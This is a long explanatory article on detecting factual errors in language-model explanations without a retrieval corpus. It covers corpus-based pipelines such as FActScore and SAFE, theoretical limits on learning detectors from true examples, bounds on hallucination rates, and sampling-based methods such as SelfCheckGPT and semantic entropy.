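# Detecting Factual Errors in LLM-Generated Explanations Without a Retrieval Corpus

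## Factual errors in explanations and how a corpus normally exposes them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write explanations on request: how a drug works, why a bridge fell, what makes a nerve fire. Some of the statements in those explanations are false. The ordinary way to find the false ones is to look each statement up in a retrieval corpus, meaning a searchable body of documents such as Wikipedia, a collection of journal abstracts or the web. Detection without a retrieval corpus tries to find them by other means, because often no document settles the point, and because searching for every statement is slow. An example makes it easier to see what those other means have to replace. This is an invented answer to the question of how a nerve cell fires and returns to rest:

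> A resting nerve cell has more potassium inside than outside and more sodium outside than inside. A stimulus opens sodium channels in the membrane. Sodium ions, which carry a positive charge, rush in and make the inside more positive. The sodium channels then close and potassium channels open. Potassium ions, also positive, flow into the cell, which brings the voltage back down.

One step is false. Potassium flows out of the cell at that point, and the loss of positive charge lowers the voltage. A factual error is a statement like this one, which is false about the world regardless of what the prompt or an attached document contains.

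Faithfulness, by contrast, is agreement with a given text. Suppose a student had pasted in lecture notes that misprinted the direction of flow and asked for an explanation based on them. The passage above would then be faithful to the notes, though still wrong, and correcting the misprint without comment would make it unfaithful. Researchers have used the word "hallucination" for factual errors, unfaithfulness and several other faults. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% of those papers defined it as an error that a model states confidently or plausibly.

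The nerve passage breaks into about ten atomic claims, short statements of one fact each, such as "sodium ions carry a positive charge" and "potassium ions flow into the cell". Someone who remembers the physiology can tell that the potassium claim is false without looking it up. A model that does the same using only what it learned in training is checking closed-book. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, formally define the task as estimating the probability that a claim is true, given only the text of that claim. They point out that a system with a search engine instead checks whether the claim is faithful to the passages it retrieved.

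### Split, search, compare, count

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out the pipeline that much later work copies. They asked three systems of the time for biographies of 183 people, all of whom had Wikipedia pages. Annotators split each biography into atomic claims, on average between 26 and 41 of them depending on the system, and labelled each claim Supported, Not-supported or Irrelevant after checking it against English Wikipedia. The score of a text is a plain fraction:

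FActScore = (atomic claims that the source supports) ÷ (all atomic claims in the text)

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Scoring individual pieces of information matters because ChatGPT averaged 4.4 pieces per sentence, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces, which a single verdict per sentence would not have separated.

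Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated it. One model splits the text into claims, a search component fetches Wikipedia passages, and another model uses the passages to label each claim "True" or "False". They also ran the last step without the passages, which gives an early measurement of closed-book checking. With ChatGPT as the checker, the closed-book version estimated InstructGPT's accuracy at 82.1% and ChatGPT's own at 90.1%, while the annotators had found 42.5% and 58.3%. Adding the passages brought the estimates much closer to the human scores, at 47.6% and 65.1%. A smaller checker built on LLaMA came within 8 points of the human scores for both systems without any passages, but random guessing would have come about as close. These results are for models from 2023.

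SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, checks claims against Google search results instead of a fixed Wikipedia page. A claim such as "They flow into the cell" is useless as a search query, so SAFE first rewrites it to stand alone, roughly as "during the falling phase of an action potential, potassium ions flow into the nerve cell". A model then decides whether the claim is relevant to the question, writes a query, reads the results, and repeats the search, five times by default, before giving a verdict. *PASS-FC* (2025) describes the output as a count of supported, irrelevant and not-supported facts.

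In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that SAFE took 28.7 minutes and cost 49 cents per answer when its steps ran one after another. They also tested it on 786 biographical facts that three people had checked using the open internet. SAFE agreed with the majority 84.5% of the time and FActScore 70.0%. FActScore did worse because it relies on a single page, which leaves out a great deal. The team's own pipeline, BAFE, tries a Wikipedia page first and uses a single Google query only for facts the page doesn't settle. It reached 89.3%, though a new method can be expected to win a comparison run by its developers.

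An explanation can also get a high supported share by making few claims. Some evaluations therefore add a recall term. *FactCorrector* (2026) divides the number of supported claims by a target number K, caps the result at 1, and combines it with the supported share into a measure called F1@K. The score depends heavily on K. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 on one set of questions with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. The supported share is the relevant part for finding false statements, because leaving out a step is a different fault from getting one wrong.

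### Where looking things up stops working

The simplest failure is that the corpus has nothing on the claim. One biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly stated that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's Wikipedia page mentions this, but FActScore checked only Flaherty's page, which doesn't, and marked the claim as unsupported. Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem with Google, where SAFE's searches often returned duplicates and snippets too short to settle whether a claim was true.

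The "not-supported" label therefore covers several kinds of claims. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 such claims from PerplexityAI and, for 13 of them, found a sentence in Wikipedia that contradicted the claim. Another 7 got the label because the page didn't mention what they claimed, such as that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities. The other 10 were subjective or irrelevant statements, annotators' mistakes and one case where Wikipedia itself was wrong.

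A pipeline that treats unsupported claims as false can mistake many true claims for errors. Suppose a corpus supports 72 of 90 true claims and none of 10 false ones. The pipeline would report 28 errors, but 18 of those claims would be true. Lack of support is still weak evidence that a claim is false, since in this example it raises the probability from 10% to about 36%. The evidence is stronger when the corpus would almost certainly contain the fact if it were true, and negligible for a detail of mechanism that nobody had a reason to write down.

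Some pipelines treat a claim as false when they find no evidence for it. BAFE classes any claim that fails both of its lookups as a factual error. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built a tool for inspecting the reasoning that models write before they answer. It flags a step as a factual error if the sources conflict or if there are none. They chose this rule to catch as many errors as possible, and they leave the user to confirm each flag. I think the same rule is harder to justify in a benchmark, where nobody confirms the flags. Claim-verification datasets such as SciFact avoid this problem with a third label for "not enough information", and the VeriScore pipeline tries to extract only claims that a search could settle.

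Sources can also disagree. FActScore assumes that they do not, that whether a source supports a claim is beyond debate, and that every claim is equally important. Wikipedia biographies are mostly consistent, but Min and colleagues found a table crediting a producer with one award for the film *Kick* and a sentence crediting him with several. They warn against using the method on debatable facts or on sources that often conflict. Research literature often has these problems. Two trials of the same drug can have conflicting results, and experts may disagree on how to label the claim.

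A third kind of failure comes from claims that are each true but do not belong together. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) had models write biographies for names that several people share. Llama-2-13B-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to an American football figure, but Wikipedia supports both, so the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100%. Chiang and Lee instead group the claims that a reader would take to be about one person and check the whole group against one page, which lowered scores by 8% to 16% for the models that mixed people up. The pipeline can also make the reverse mistake, marking a correct inference as unsupported when an explanation combines results from two papers and no single passage contains the combination.

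The most damaging errors that a corpus check misses in explanations are errors about cause. Suppose the nerve passage had ended differently: "The sodium–potassium pump pushes three sodium ions out for every two potassium ions it brings in. Within a few milliseconds the voltage is back near its resting level." Both sentences are true, but a reader will wrongly conclude that the pump brought the voltage down. Potassium leaving through open channels causes nearly all of the drop. No atomic claim contains the mistake, so checking each claim against a corpus won't find it.

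Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested this blind spot in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They broke summaries of books and television episodes into events and had GPT-4o mini retell the same events in another order, so that the implied causes changed. FActScore, running on GPT-4o mini, ranked a true summary above a reordered one 50% of the time, no better than chance. The best checker they tried, GPT-4o mini reading the whole text at once, did so 64% of the time.

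Newer small models produce such distortions without being asked to. Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, had GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 retell news articles as stories. Among 562 stories that contradicted nothing in their articles, 34% blurred who did what to whom or separated a stated cause from its effect, according to at least one model judge. Two judges agreed on a distortion in only 27 of the 562, so the true rate is uncertain. Both experiments measure faithfulness to a source, but a checker that drops the links between claims will also miss a link that is false about the world.

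### Long texts and rare errors

Many long texts will contain an error even when each claim is very likely to be right. If each of 19 independent claims is right 95% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95^19, or about 38%. For 95% of such texts to be free of error, each claim would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

The 95% is a realistic figure for a model of 2024. Zhao and colleagues found that 94.5% of the claims in GPT-4o's biographies were supported when they asked for 100 words, and 90.5% at around 500. They attribute the drop mainly to the model running out of facts it knows reliably about a topic and moving on to less reliable details. The assumption that errors are independent is rougher. Within an answer, they found a correlation of only about 0.1 between errors in adjacent claims, and almost none between errors further apart. But some topics are harder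 than others throughout, which concentrates the errors in fewer texts. If claims were always right in half of all texts and right 90% of the time in the other half, the average would still be 95%, but about 57% of texts would have no errors.

A detector usually gives each claim a suspicion score, and researchers commonly grade it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct claim. Suppose two errors score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct claims score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of an error and a correct claim, the error scores higher in five, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

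The usefulness of a detector's flags depends heavily on how common errors are, which AUROC does not take into account. For example, a detector's threshold might be set so that it catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct claims. If 400 of 1,000 claims are false, it raises 320 correct flags and 60 false alarms, so 84% of its flags are right. If only 50 are false, it raises 40 correct flags and 95 false alarms, so 30% are right. Its AUROC is the same in both cases. As models make fewer errors, a detector has to improve to keep the same share of its flags correct.

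### How often current models guess

Models still often get closed-book answers wrong, frequently when they could have admitted they didn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), built for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tests this with 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics. Models get no tools and are instructed that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The answer is 24.8; "25" counts as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and "I'm not certain" as not attempted. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all answers that were not fully correct. It measures guessing, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong.

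In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the question set, removing questions that had become too easy and rewriting faulty ones, so older scores are not comparable with newer ones. On the new set, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In mid-November the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

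Models that know more still often give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it answered about 12% of questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it did not get right. These rates are for short answers and do not carry over to explanations, but they suggest that many errors in current models' text will appear without a hedge.

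### Evidence that needs no corpus

Without documents, a checker can ask the same model the question again and compare the answers. If potassium leaves the nerve cell in nine of ten new answers and enters it in the tenth, the tenth looks suspect. This comparison can't detect a self-consistent error, which is a wrong answer that the model repeats with the same meaning every time. It also requires the original question, so Vazhentsev and colleagues excluded such methods from their tests of stand-alone claims.

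Anyone who can run the model on their own machines can look at its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token (a word or part of a word) at each layer. A small classifier, or probe, can learn from labelled examples which patterns in these numbers tend to accompany false statements. Most commercial models do not expose their hidden states to outsiders.

A judge is a second language model prompted to decide, from the explanation's text alone, whether the explanation is correct. The closed-book checker in the FActScore experiment was an early example. It tended to accept false claims, which is the main error to watch for in later judges.

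Confident errors are hard for many of these methods. Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models. The detectors gave higher suspicion scores to answers that openly expressed uncertainty, which already warn the reader, than to errors stated flatly.

An explanation's own reasoning can also expose an error. In the nerve passage, positive ions enter the cell and the voltage falls as a result, but a few lines earlier, positive ions entering the cell make the inside more positive. A reader can notice this contradiction without a reference work, although the contradiction alone does not show which statement is wrong. The version with the pump does not contradict itself, so a check for internal consistency would not flag it.

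## A proof that true examples alone cannot train a reliable detector

A detector that works without documents has to learn the difference between true and false statements from examples. True examples are easy to get because textbooks and encyclopedias are full of them, but someone usually has to find and label false ones. Karbasi, Montasser, Sous and Velegkas (2025) proved that true examples alone are not enough for most versions of the problem, even with unlimited time, and that adding labelled false examples makes reliable detection possible.

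### A guessing game about truth

The proof treats learning as a game between an algorithm and an opponent. The opponent chooses K, the set of all true statements, from a numbered and possibly infinite list of candidate sets, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. The algorithm has this list but is not told which set is K. The opponent then reveals the members of K one at a time, in any order, as long as every member eventually appears. Another set, G, contains every statement the language model can produce. At each step, the algorithm can check whether a particular statement belongs to G or to one of the candidates, and must then decide whether all of G lies inside K. The model "hallucinates" in this setting if any statement in G falls outside K.

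The algorithm detects hallucinations "in the limit" if, for every choice of K, G and the order of examples, all its answers are correct from some step onwards. Mistakes before that step do not count. The step can come arbitrarily late, and the algorithm gets no signal on passing it.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the game with whole numbers in place of statements. L₁ contains every whole number, L₂ the multiples of 2, L₃ the multiples of 3, and so on. Suppose K is the multiples of 6 and the model produces the multiples of 3, so 3, 9 and 15 are errors. If the opponent starts with 12, 24 and 36, the multiples of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 all fit. The multiples of 1, 2 and 3 each contain all of K, so they will fit every later example too, and discarding candidates that conflict with the examples will never isolate K. For this family, though, the algorithm can succeed by always guessing the multiples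 of the smallest number seen so far. Once 6 appears, the guess is right and never changes, so the algorithm can tell that 3 is an error.

### Detection is exactly as hard as identification

The smallest-number rule solves language identification in the limit, a problem E. Mark Gold posed in 1967. A "language" here is any set of strings, and the task is to eventually settle on K from among the candidates. Karbasi and colleagues' main theorem is that, for a countable collection of candidates (one that fits in a numbered list), detection in the limit is possible exactly when identification in the limit is.

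An algorithm that can identify K is easy to turn into a detector. At step t, the detector takes the current guess for K and checks the first t statements in some fixed ordering of all statements. It reports a hallucination if any of them is in G but not in the guessed set. The guess eventually settles on K. If G lies inside K, the false alarms then stop. If G contains a false statement, the detector reaches it after finitely many steps and, once the guess has settled, reports a hallucination at every step from then on.

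The reverse is less obvious, because a detector only gives a yes or no about one set. At step t, the algorithm takes the first t candidates, drops any that lack an example already revealed, and runs the detector on each remaining candidate in place of the model's set G. Its guess is the lowest-numbered candidate that the detector accepts. When K is the multiples of 6, the multiples of 4 and 5 drop out as soon as 6 appears. The multiples of 1, 2 and 3 never drop out, but they contain numbers outside K, so the detector eventually rejects them. It eventually accepts K. Only finitely many candidates come before K, so after some step the guess stays on K.

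Identification from true examples is often impossible, so by this equivalence detection is too. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, trace the difficulty to over-generalisation. If an algorithm guesses a set that is too large, every true example fits the guess, so no example can reveal the error.

Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 exactly when an algorithm can avoid this. Each candidate must have a "tell-tale", a finite group of its members that no smaller candidate inside it fully contains. Once the tell-tale has appeared, the algorithm can guess that candidate without the risk that K is a smaller set inside it. The tell-tale for the multiples of 6 is the number 6, since any candidate containing 6 contains every multiple of 6. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) stresses that the algorithm must also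 have a way to find the tell-tales.

*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) discusses a family that fails the condition. One candidate contains every whole number, and each of the others leaves out a single number. The full set has no tell-tale, because any finite group of numbers is also contained in a candidate that leaves out a number outside the group.

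The opponent can use this to defeat any detector. Let G contain every number, and let the opponent reveal 2, 3, 4 and so on while holding back 1. If the opponent never revealed 1, K would be "everything except 1", so the detector must at some point report a hallucination. The opponent then reveals 1, holds back another number that has not yet appeared until the detector reports a hallucination again, and keeps repeating this step. The opponent eventually reveals every number, so K is the full set and G contains no errors, but the detector raises infinitely many false alarms.

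### What one false example adds

In the same family, learning that 7 is false leaves only one candidate, "everything except 7". No finite number of true examples can narrow the candidates to one, because each true example rules out only the candidate that excludes it, and infinitely many remain.

Karbasi and colleagues' positive result holds for every countable collection. The opponent now has to list all statements, true and false, with correct labels. The detector reports a hallucination if G contains any statement that has been labeled "false". It never raises an alarm when G is free of errors, and it detects any G that contains an error after finitely many steps, because that error eventually appears in the list with its label.

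This detector only looks statements up in a growing list of known errors, so it can't flag a false statement that nobody has labelled yet, which a useful detector must do. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong. Their result gives a reason to train on labelled errors, as the probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) do, but it doesn't show that such training generalises to new errors.

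### Where real text differs from the game

True text often contains the information that a false label would give. For example, the true sentence "Potassium does not flow into the cell at this point" implies that "Potassium flows into the cell at this point" is false. Suppose every candidate set contains exactly one of each statement and its denial. Then no candidate can be a proper subset of another. If the larger set had an extra statement, the smaller one would have to contain its denial, and the larger set would then contain both. Angluin's condition therefore holds, and detection from true examples becomes possible in the limit. So the impossibility depends on true statements leaving open which other statements are false. Real text is somewhere in between, since textbooks deny some common mistakes but only a tiny share of the false statements a model could make.

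The impossibility result also requires infinitely many candidate sets of true statements. If statements can be at most 200 characters long, there are only finitely many such sets, and Gold showed that an algorithm can eventually identify the correct set in any finite collection. This guarantee has little practical value, because the algorithm may need an enormous number of examples. Suppose at most one of a million statements is false. One example labelled false would identify it, but after 999,000 different true examples, a learner still can't tell which of the remaining 1,000 is false, or whether any is.

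Other assumptions make the detector's task too easy. One is that the opponent eventually reveals every true statement, which no training corpus does. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) studies the case where the opponent may reveal only an infinite subset of K. If K is the multiples of 6 but only multiples of 12 appear, no algorithm can tell whether 6 is in K, even though this family was easy with a complete list.

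The yes-or-no question about G is also of limited use. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that language models commonly give every string a nonzero probability. G would contain every string, so the right answer for any such model would be "hallucinates". Users need to know how often errors occur and which sentences contain them. Karbasi and colleagues suggest asking instead whether the density of errors exceeds a threshold. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) makes a similar change in the theory of text generation, allowing an algorithm to err forever as long as its errors stay below a given fraction of its output.

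The game has no prompts either, and it concerns the worst case. A detector could judge 99% of the claims in ordinary explanations correctly and still fail in the game, because some choice of K and some order of examples would keep it changing its answer forever. The theorems therefore do not set an upper limit on a detector's AUROC.

### Why models trained on true text still make errors

In this game, producing true statements is easier than checking a model. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for every countable collection, an algorithm can learn from true examples alone to produce only new true statements from some step onwards. But its output becomes less varied, because, as Kalavasis and colleagues describe it, the algorithm gives up more and more of what it could say to stay correct.

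A language model in pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict the next word of a large body of text, cannot retreat like this, because its objective is to match the full range of that text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that under this demand, generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. They assume that the training text contains no errors at all, and they divide all plausible texts into a valid set V and an error set E. An "Is-It-Valid" test then draws half its items from the training distribution and half at random from E. Any language model can take the test: it classifies a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is a lower bound:

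share of generated texts that are errors ≥ 2 × (share of test items misclassified) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of training text that lie above the threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

The proof treats the two sides of the threshold separately. Each error above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. Suppose 30% of the training text falls there, which is 15% of the test. Calibration means that about 30% of the model's output falls there too. Valid texts can account for little of that output, since each has a probability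 of at most 1/|E| and there are far fewer valid texts than errors. The rest of that output consists of errors.

The bound can be very tight, as it is for a birthday that never appears in training. One date is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as invalid. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half the test. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

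### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model meets such gaps by using an idea of Alan Turing's. The share of items in a sample that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This applies to arbitrary facts, which a model can't infer from patterns in other facts.

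The guaranteed error rate can be well below the share of birthdays seen only once. With N training examples, the full bound subtracts three terms from that share: δ, a small term for the number of possible wrong answers, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N. For a perfectly calibrated model and a million examples, a 20% share guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%. With 100 million examples, the guarantee rises to about 18%.

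Miao and Kearns ran controlled simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) and found that the error rate rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, which halved the error rate in some cases.

Models can make many errors on a topic even when only a small share of its facts appear just once in the training data. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts country capitals with references to books and articles. Both tend to appear many times in training data, so the bound is close to zero for each and doesn't show how often models get them wrong. Models rarely get capitals wrong, but they have often invented references, which the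 paper suggests may come from a poor internal representation of the facts. In a scientific explanation, the bound gives more reason to suspect a detail such as a measured value from a single paper than a mechanism that every textbook repeats, although a model can still get the mechanism wrong.

The bound applies to pretrained models, and later training can break the calibration it relies on. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system never errs, but it is badly calibrated as a model of its training text. Current chat models can also abstain, and in the Artificial Analysis tests they differed widely in how often they did.

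The bound also implies that if a calibrated model rarely errs, its own probabilities separate valid texts from random errors well. But a detector has to catch the errors that a model actually writes, including those to which the model gives a high probability, and the threshold test accepts all of these. Errors about facts the model never learned are easier to detect, because the model spreads its probability over many possible answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

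## Comparing an explanation with the model's other answers

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. A program can detect the conflict by comparing the answers, without knowing the true date. Several detectors work this way, and the simplest need only the text that a commercial model returns.

### Scoring each sentence against new samples

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, turned this comparison into a score for each sentence of a longer passage. Their method sends the same prompt to the model again, several times, with a temperature setting that makes the output vary. It then compares each sentence of the original with each new passage. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of comparing them. In the most accurate, a language model reads one sentence and one new passage and answers whether the passage supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no"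 as 1 and any other reply as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average over all N new passages:

S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) ÷ N

Suppose the model that wrote the nerve passage writes 20 more, and potassium leaves the cell in 17 of them and enters it in 3. The sentence saying that potassium flows in then scores 17/20, or 0.85. A new passage that doesn't mention potassium should also get a "no", so a true detail that the model seldom mentions can look suspicious, just as it can when a corpus has nothing on the claim. A version that needs less compute uses an entailment model, a small model that decides whether one text supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. This version averages the probability of contradiction and ignores the neutral category.

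In the test, GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) wrote Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, nearly all of them people, whose real articles were among the longest in the WikiBio dataset. Annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences in these passages and found major inaccuracies in 40%, minor ones in 33% and none in 27%. GPT-3 also wrote 20 more samples for each passage.

Manakul and colleagues graded the detectors by AUC-PR, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, recall is the share of wrong sentences that get flagged, and AUC-PR is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Flagging sentences at random would score 73.0 out of 100, because 73.0% of the sentences in the dataset were wrong. The yes/no version of SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4 and the entailment version 92.5. Averaging the probabilities GPT-3 had given its own words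 scored 83.2.

The high baseline makes these scores look better than they are. A harder test was to find the sentences with major inaccuracies in passages that were not entirely invented. The yes/no version scored 53.2 on this test, against 29.7 for random flagging. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the score rose to 65.3. The same replacement made almost no difference on the easier test (93.6 against 93.4). So the samples were a good substitute for a reference text when spotting mostly fictional biographies, but a weaker one when finding the inaccurate sentences in a partly accurate text, which is closer to what current models write.

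Biographies also suit the method because two correct ones will share many facts. *SelfCheck-Eval* (2025) applied the entailment version to answers to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The correlation between the method's scores and human scores for whole passages was 0.74 on the GPT-3 biographies and 0.05 on the AIME answers. One likely reason is that two correct solutions can take different routes and share few sentences, so disagreement between samples is weak evidence of a mistake. Explanations fall somewhere between biographies and mathematical solutions. Correct accounts of a nerve impulse all have potassium leaving the cell, but they can differ in their details and examples.

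### Semantic entropy

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) gave the comparison a more formal basis. The paper targets confabulations, which it defines as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib might sometimes answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently, such as those caused by a common misconception in its training data.

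Entropy measures how widely probability spreads over the possible outcomes. Applied to the exact wording of answers it misleads, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" would count as three outcomes. Semantic entropy counts meanings instead, in three steps:

1. The model answers the question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
2. A second model sorts the answers into clusters. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. Each new answer needs comparing with only one member of every existing cluster, and it starts a cluster of its own if it matches none.
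3. The method adds up the probability of the answers in each cluster c to get P(c), scales these so that they sum to 1, and computes the entropy:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

If the model's probabilities are not available, a discrete version uses the share of answers in each cluster. Suppose ten answers form clusters of 6, 3 and 1. Then P(c) is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.90 nats (the unit for entropy with natural logarithms). For ten answers, the entropy ranges from 0 when they all have the same meaning to ln 10, or about 2.30, when each has a different meaning.

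The score is for the question as a whole, not for any particular answer. In the example, it is 0.90 whether the user saw the answer that came up six times or the one that came up once. This mattered little in the *Nature* experiments because the tested answer came from a separate low-temperature sample, which tends to be the model's most likely answer.

Clustering can also go wrong. Llama 2 Chat 70B was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it gave the full date, 1 October 1998, in some answers and only the year in others. The second model put these in different clusters, so the answer looked uncertain when it was not. For an explanation, someone has to decide how large a difference in detail counts as a difference in meaning, and the right choice depends on the reader.

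Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google queries and arithmetic word problems. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wording, 0.698 for showing the model its own alternative answers and asking whether the main one was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states. The test included errors that the models made consistently, which semantic entropy is not meant to catch. GPT-4 decided which answers were right by comparing them with reference answers, and other researchers have since re-scored the method with better labels.

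The result does not hold for every kind of task. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba et al., 2026) compared 46 measures of uncertainty on four tasks, using three older models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. A measure's rank on one task was almost unrelated to its rank on another. When answers had to stay faithful to a supplied text, the number of tokens in the answer predicted Llama-2-13B's errors (AUROC 0.75) better than any of the 46 measures did.

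### From short answers to paragraphs

A paragraph makes many claims, and two good paragraphs on the same subject rarely make all the same ones. Resampling one sentence at a time does not solve this, because the next sentence of a biography might be about the person's family in one sample and their job in another, even when the model is sure of both. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 split the paragraph into atomic claims and write, for each claim, six questions it might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, as briefly as possible. For each question, the method computes the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, then averages it over the six questions.

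For the claim that potassium ions flow into the cell, one question might be which way potassium moves while the voltage falls. If all three new answers are "out", they form one cluster, the claim forms another, and the entropy is 0.56. If the new answers are "in", "in" and "out", the clusters still have three members and one, so the entropy is the same. Entropy therefore does not distinguish a claim that every new answer contradicts from one that most of them support. The share of new answers that disagree with the claim, as in SelfCheckGPT, would be 1.0 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. This share seems the better measure when a model gives one answer inside a long text and another when asked directly.

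Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little coverage elsewhere. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, whether or not GPT-4 was also shown the alternative answers. The sample is small, and the claims are again biographical. Farquhar and colleagues report that most of the method's mistakes came from poorly targeted questions.

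The method takes about 20 model calls per claim, two to write the questions and 18 to answer them, not counting the comparison of meanings. The ten claims in the nerve passage would take about 200 calls. Like FActScore, the method would miss the false suggestion that the sodium–potassium pump brings the voltage down, because the new answers would confirm each separate claim. A question about what lowers the voltage might expose the mistake, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that such a question will be included.

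### Smaller units and fewer calls

In one of the test biographies, GPT-3 described the Bosnian goalkeeper Kenan Hasagić as a Bosnian professional footballer who plays in midfield for Željezničar, and gave a wrong date of birth. SelfCheckGPT gave the whole sentence the maximum score of 1.0. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to break the passage into facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Kenan Hasagić, nationality, Bosnian). It scored the nationality at 0.00, the occupation at 0.20, the position at 0.55 and the date of birth at 1.00.

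The simplest way of scoring extracts facts from the new samples too, and counts:

score of a fact = 1 − (samples that contain the fact) ÷ (all samples)

A second version has a language model decide whether each sample's list of facts supports the fact in question, and a third has the model check the fact against the sample's text instead. The average GPT-3 biography has 8 sentences and about 23 facts. With 20 samples, simple counting takes 2 + 8 + 20 = 30 calls, while checking every fact against the text takes 2 + 8 + 23 × 20 = 470. The yes/no version of SelfCheckGPT takes 8 × 20 = 160. These counts exclude generating the 20 samples, which all of these methods need.

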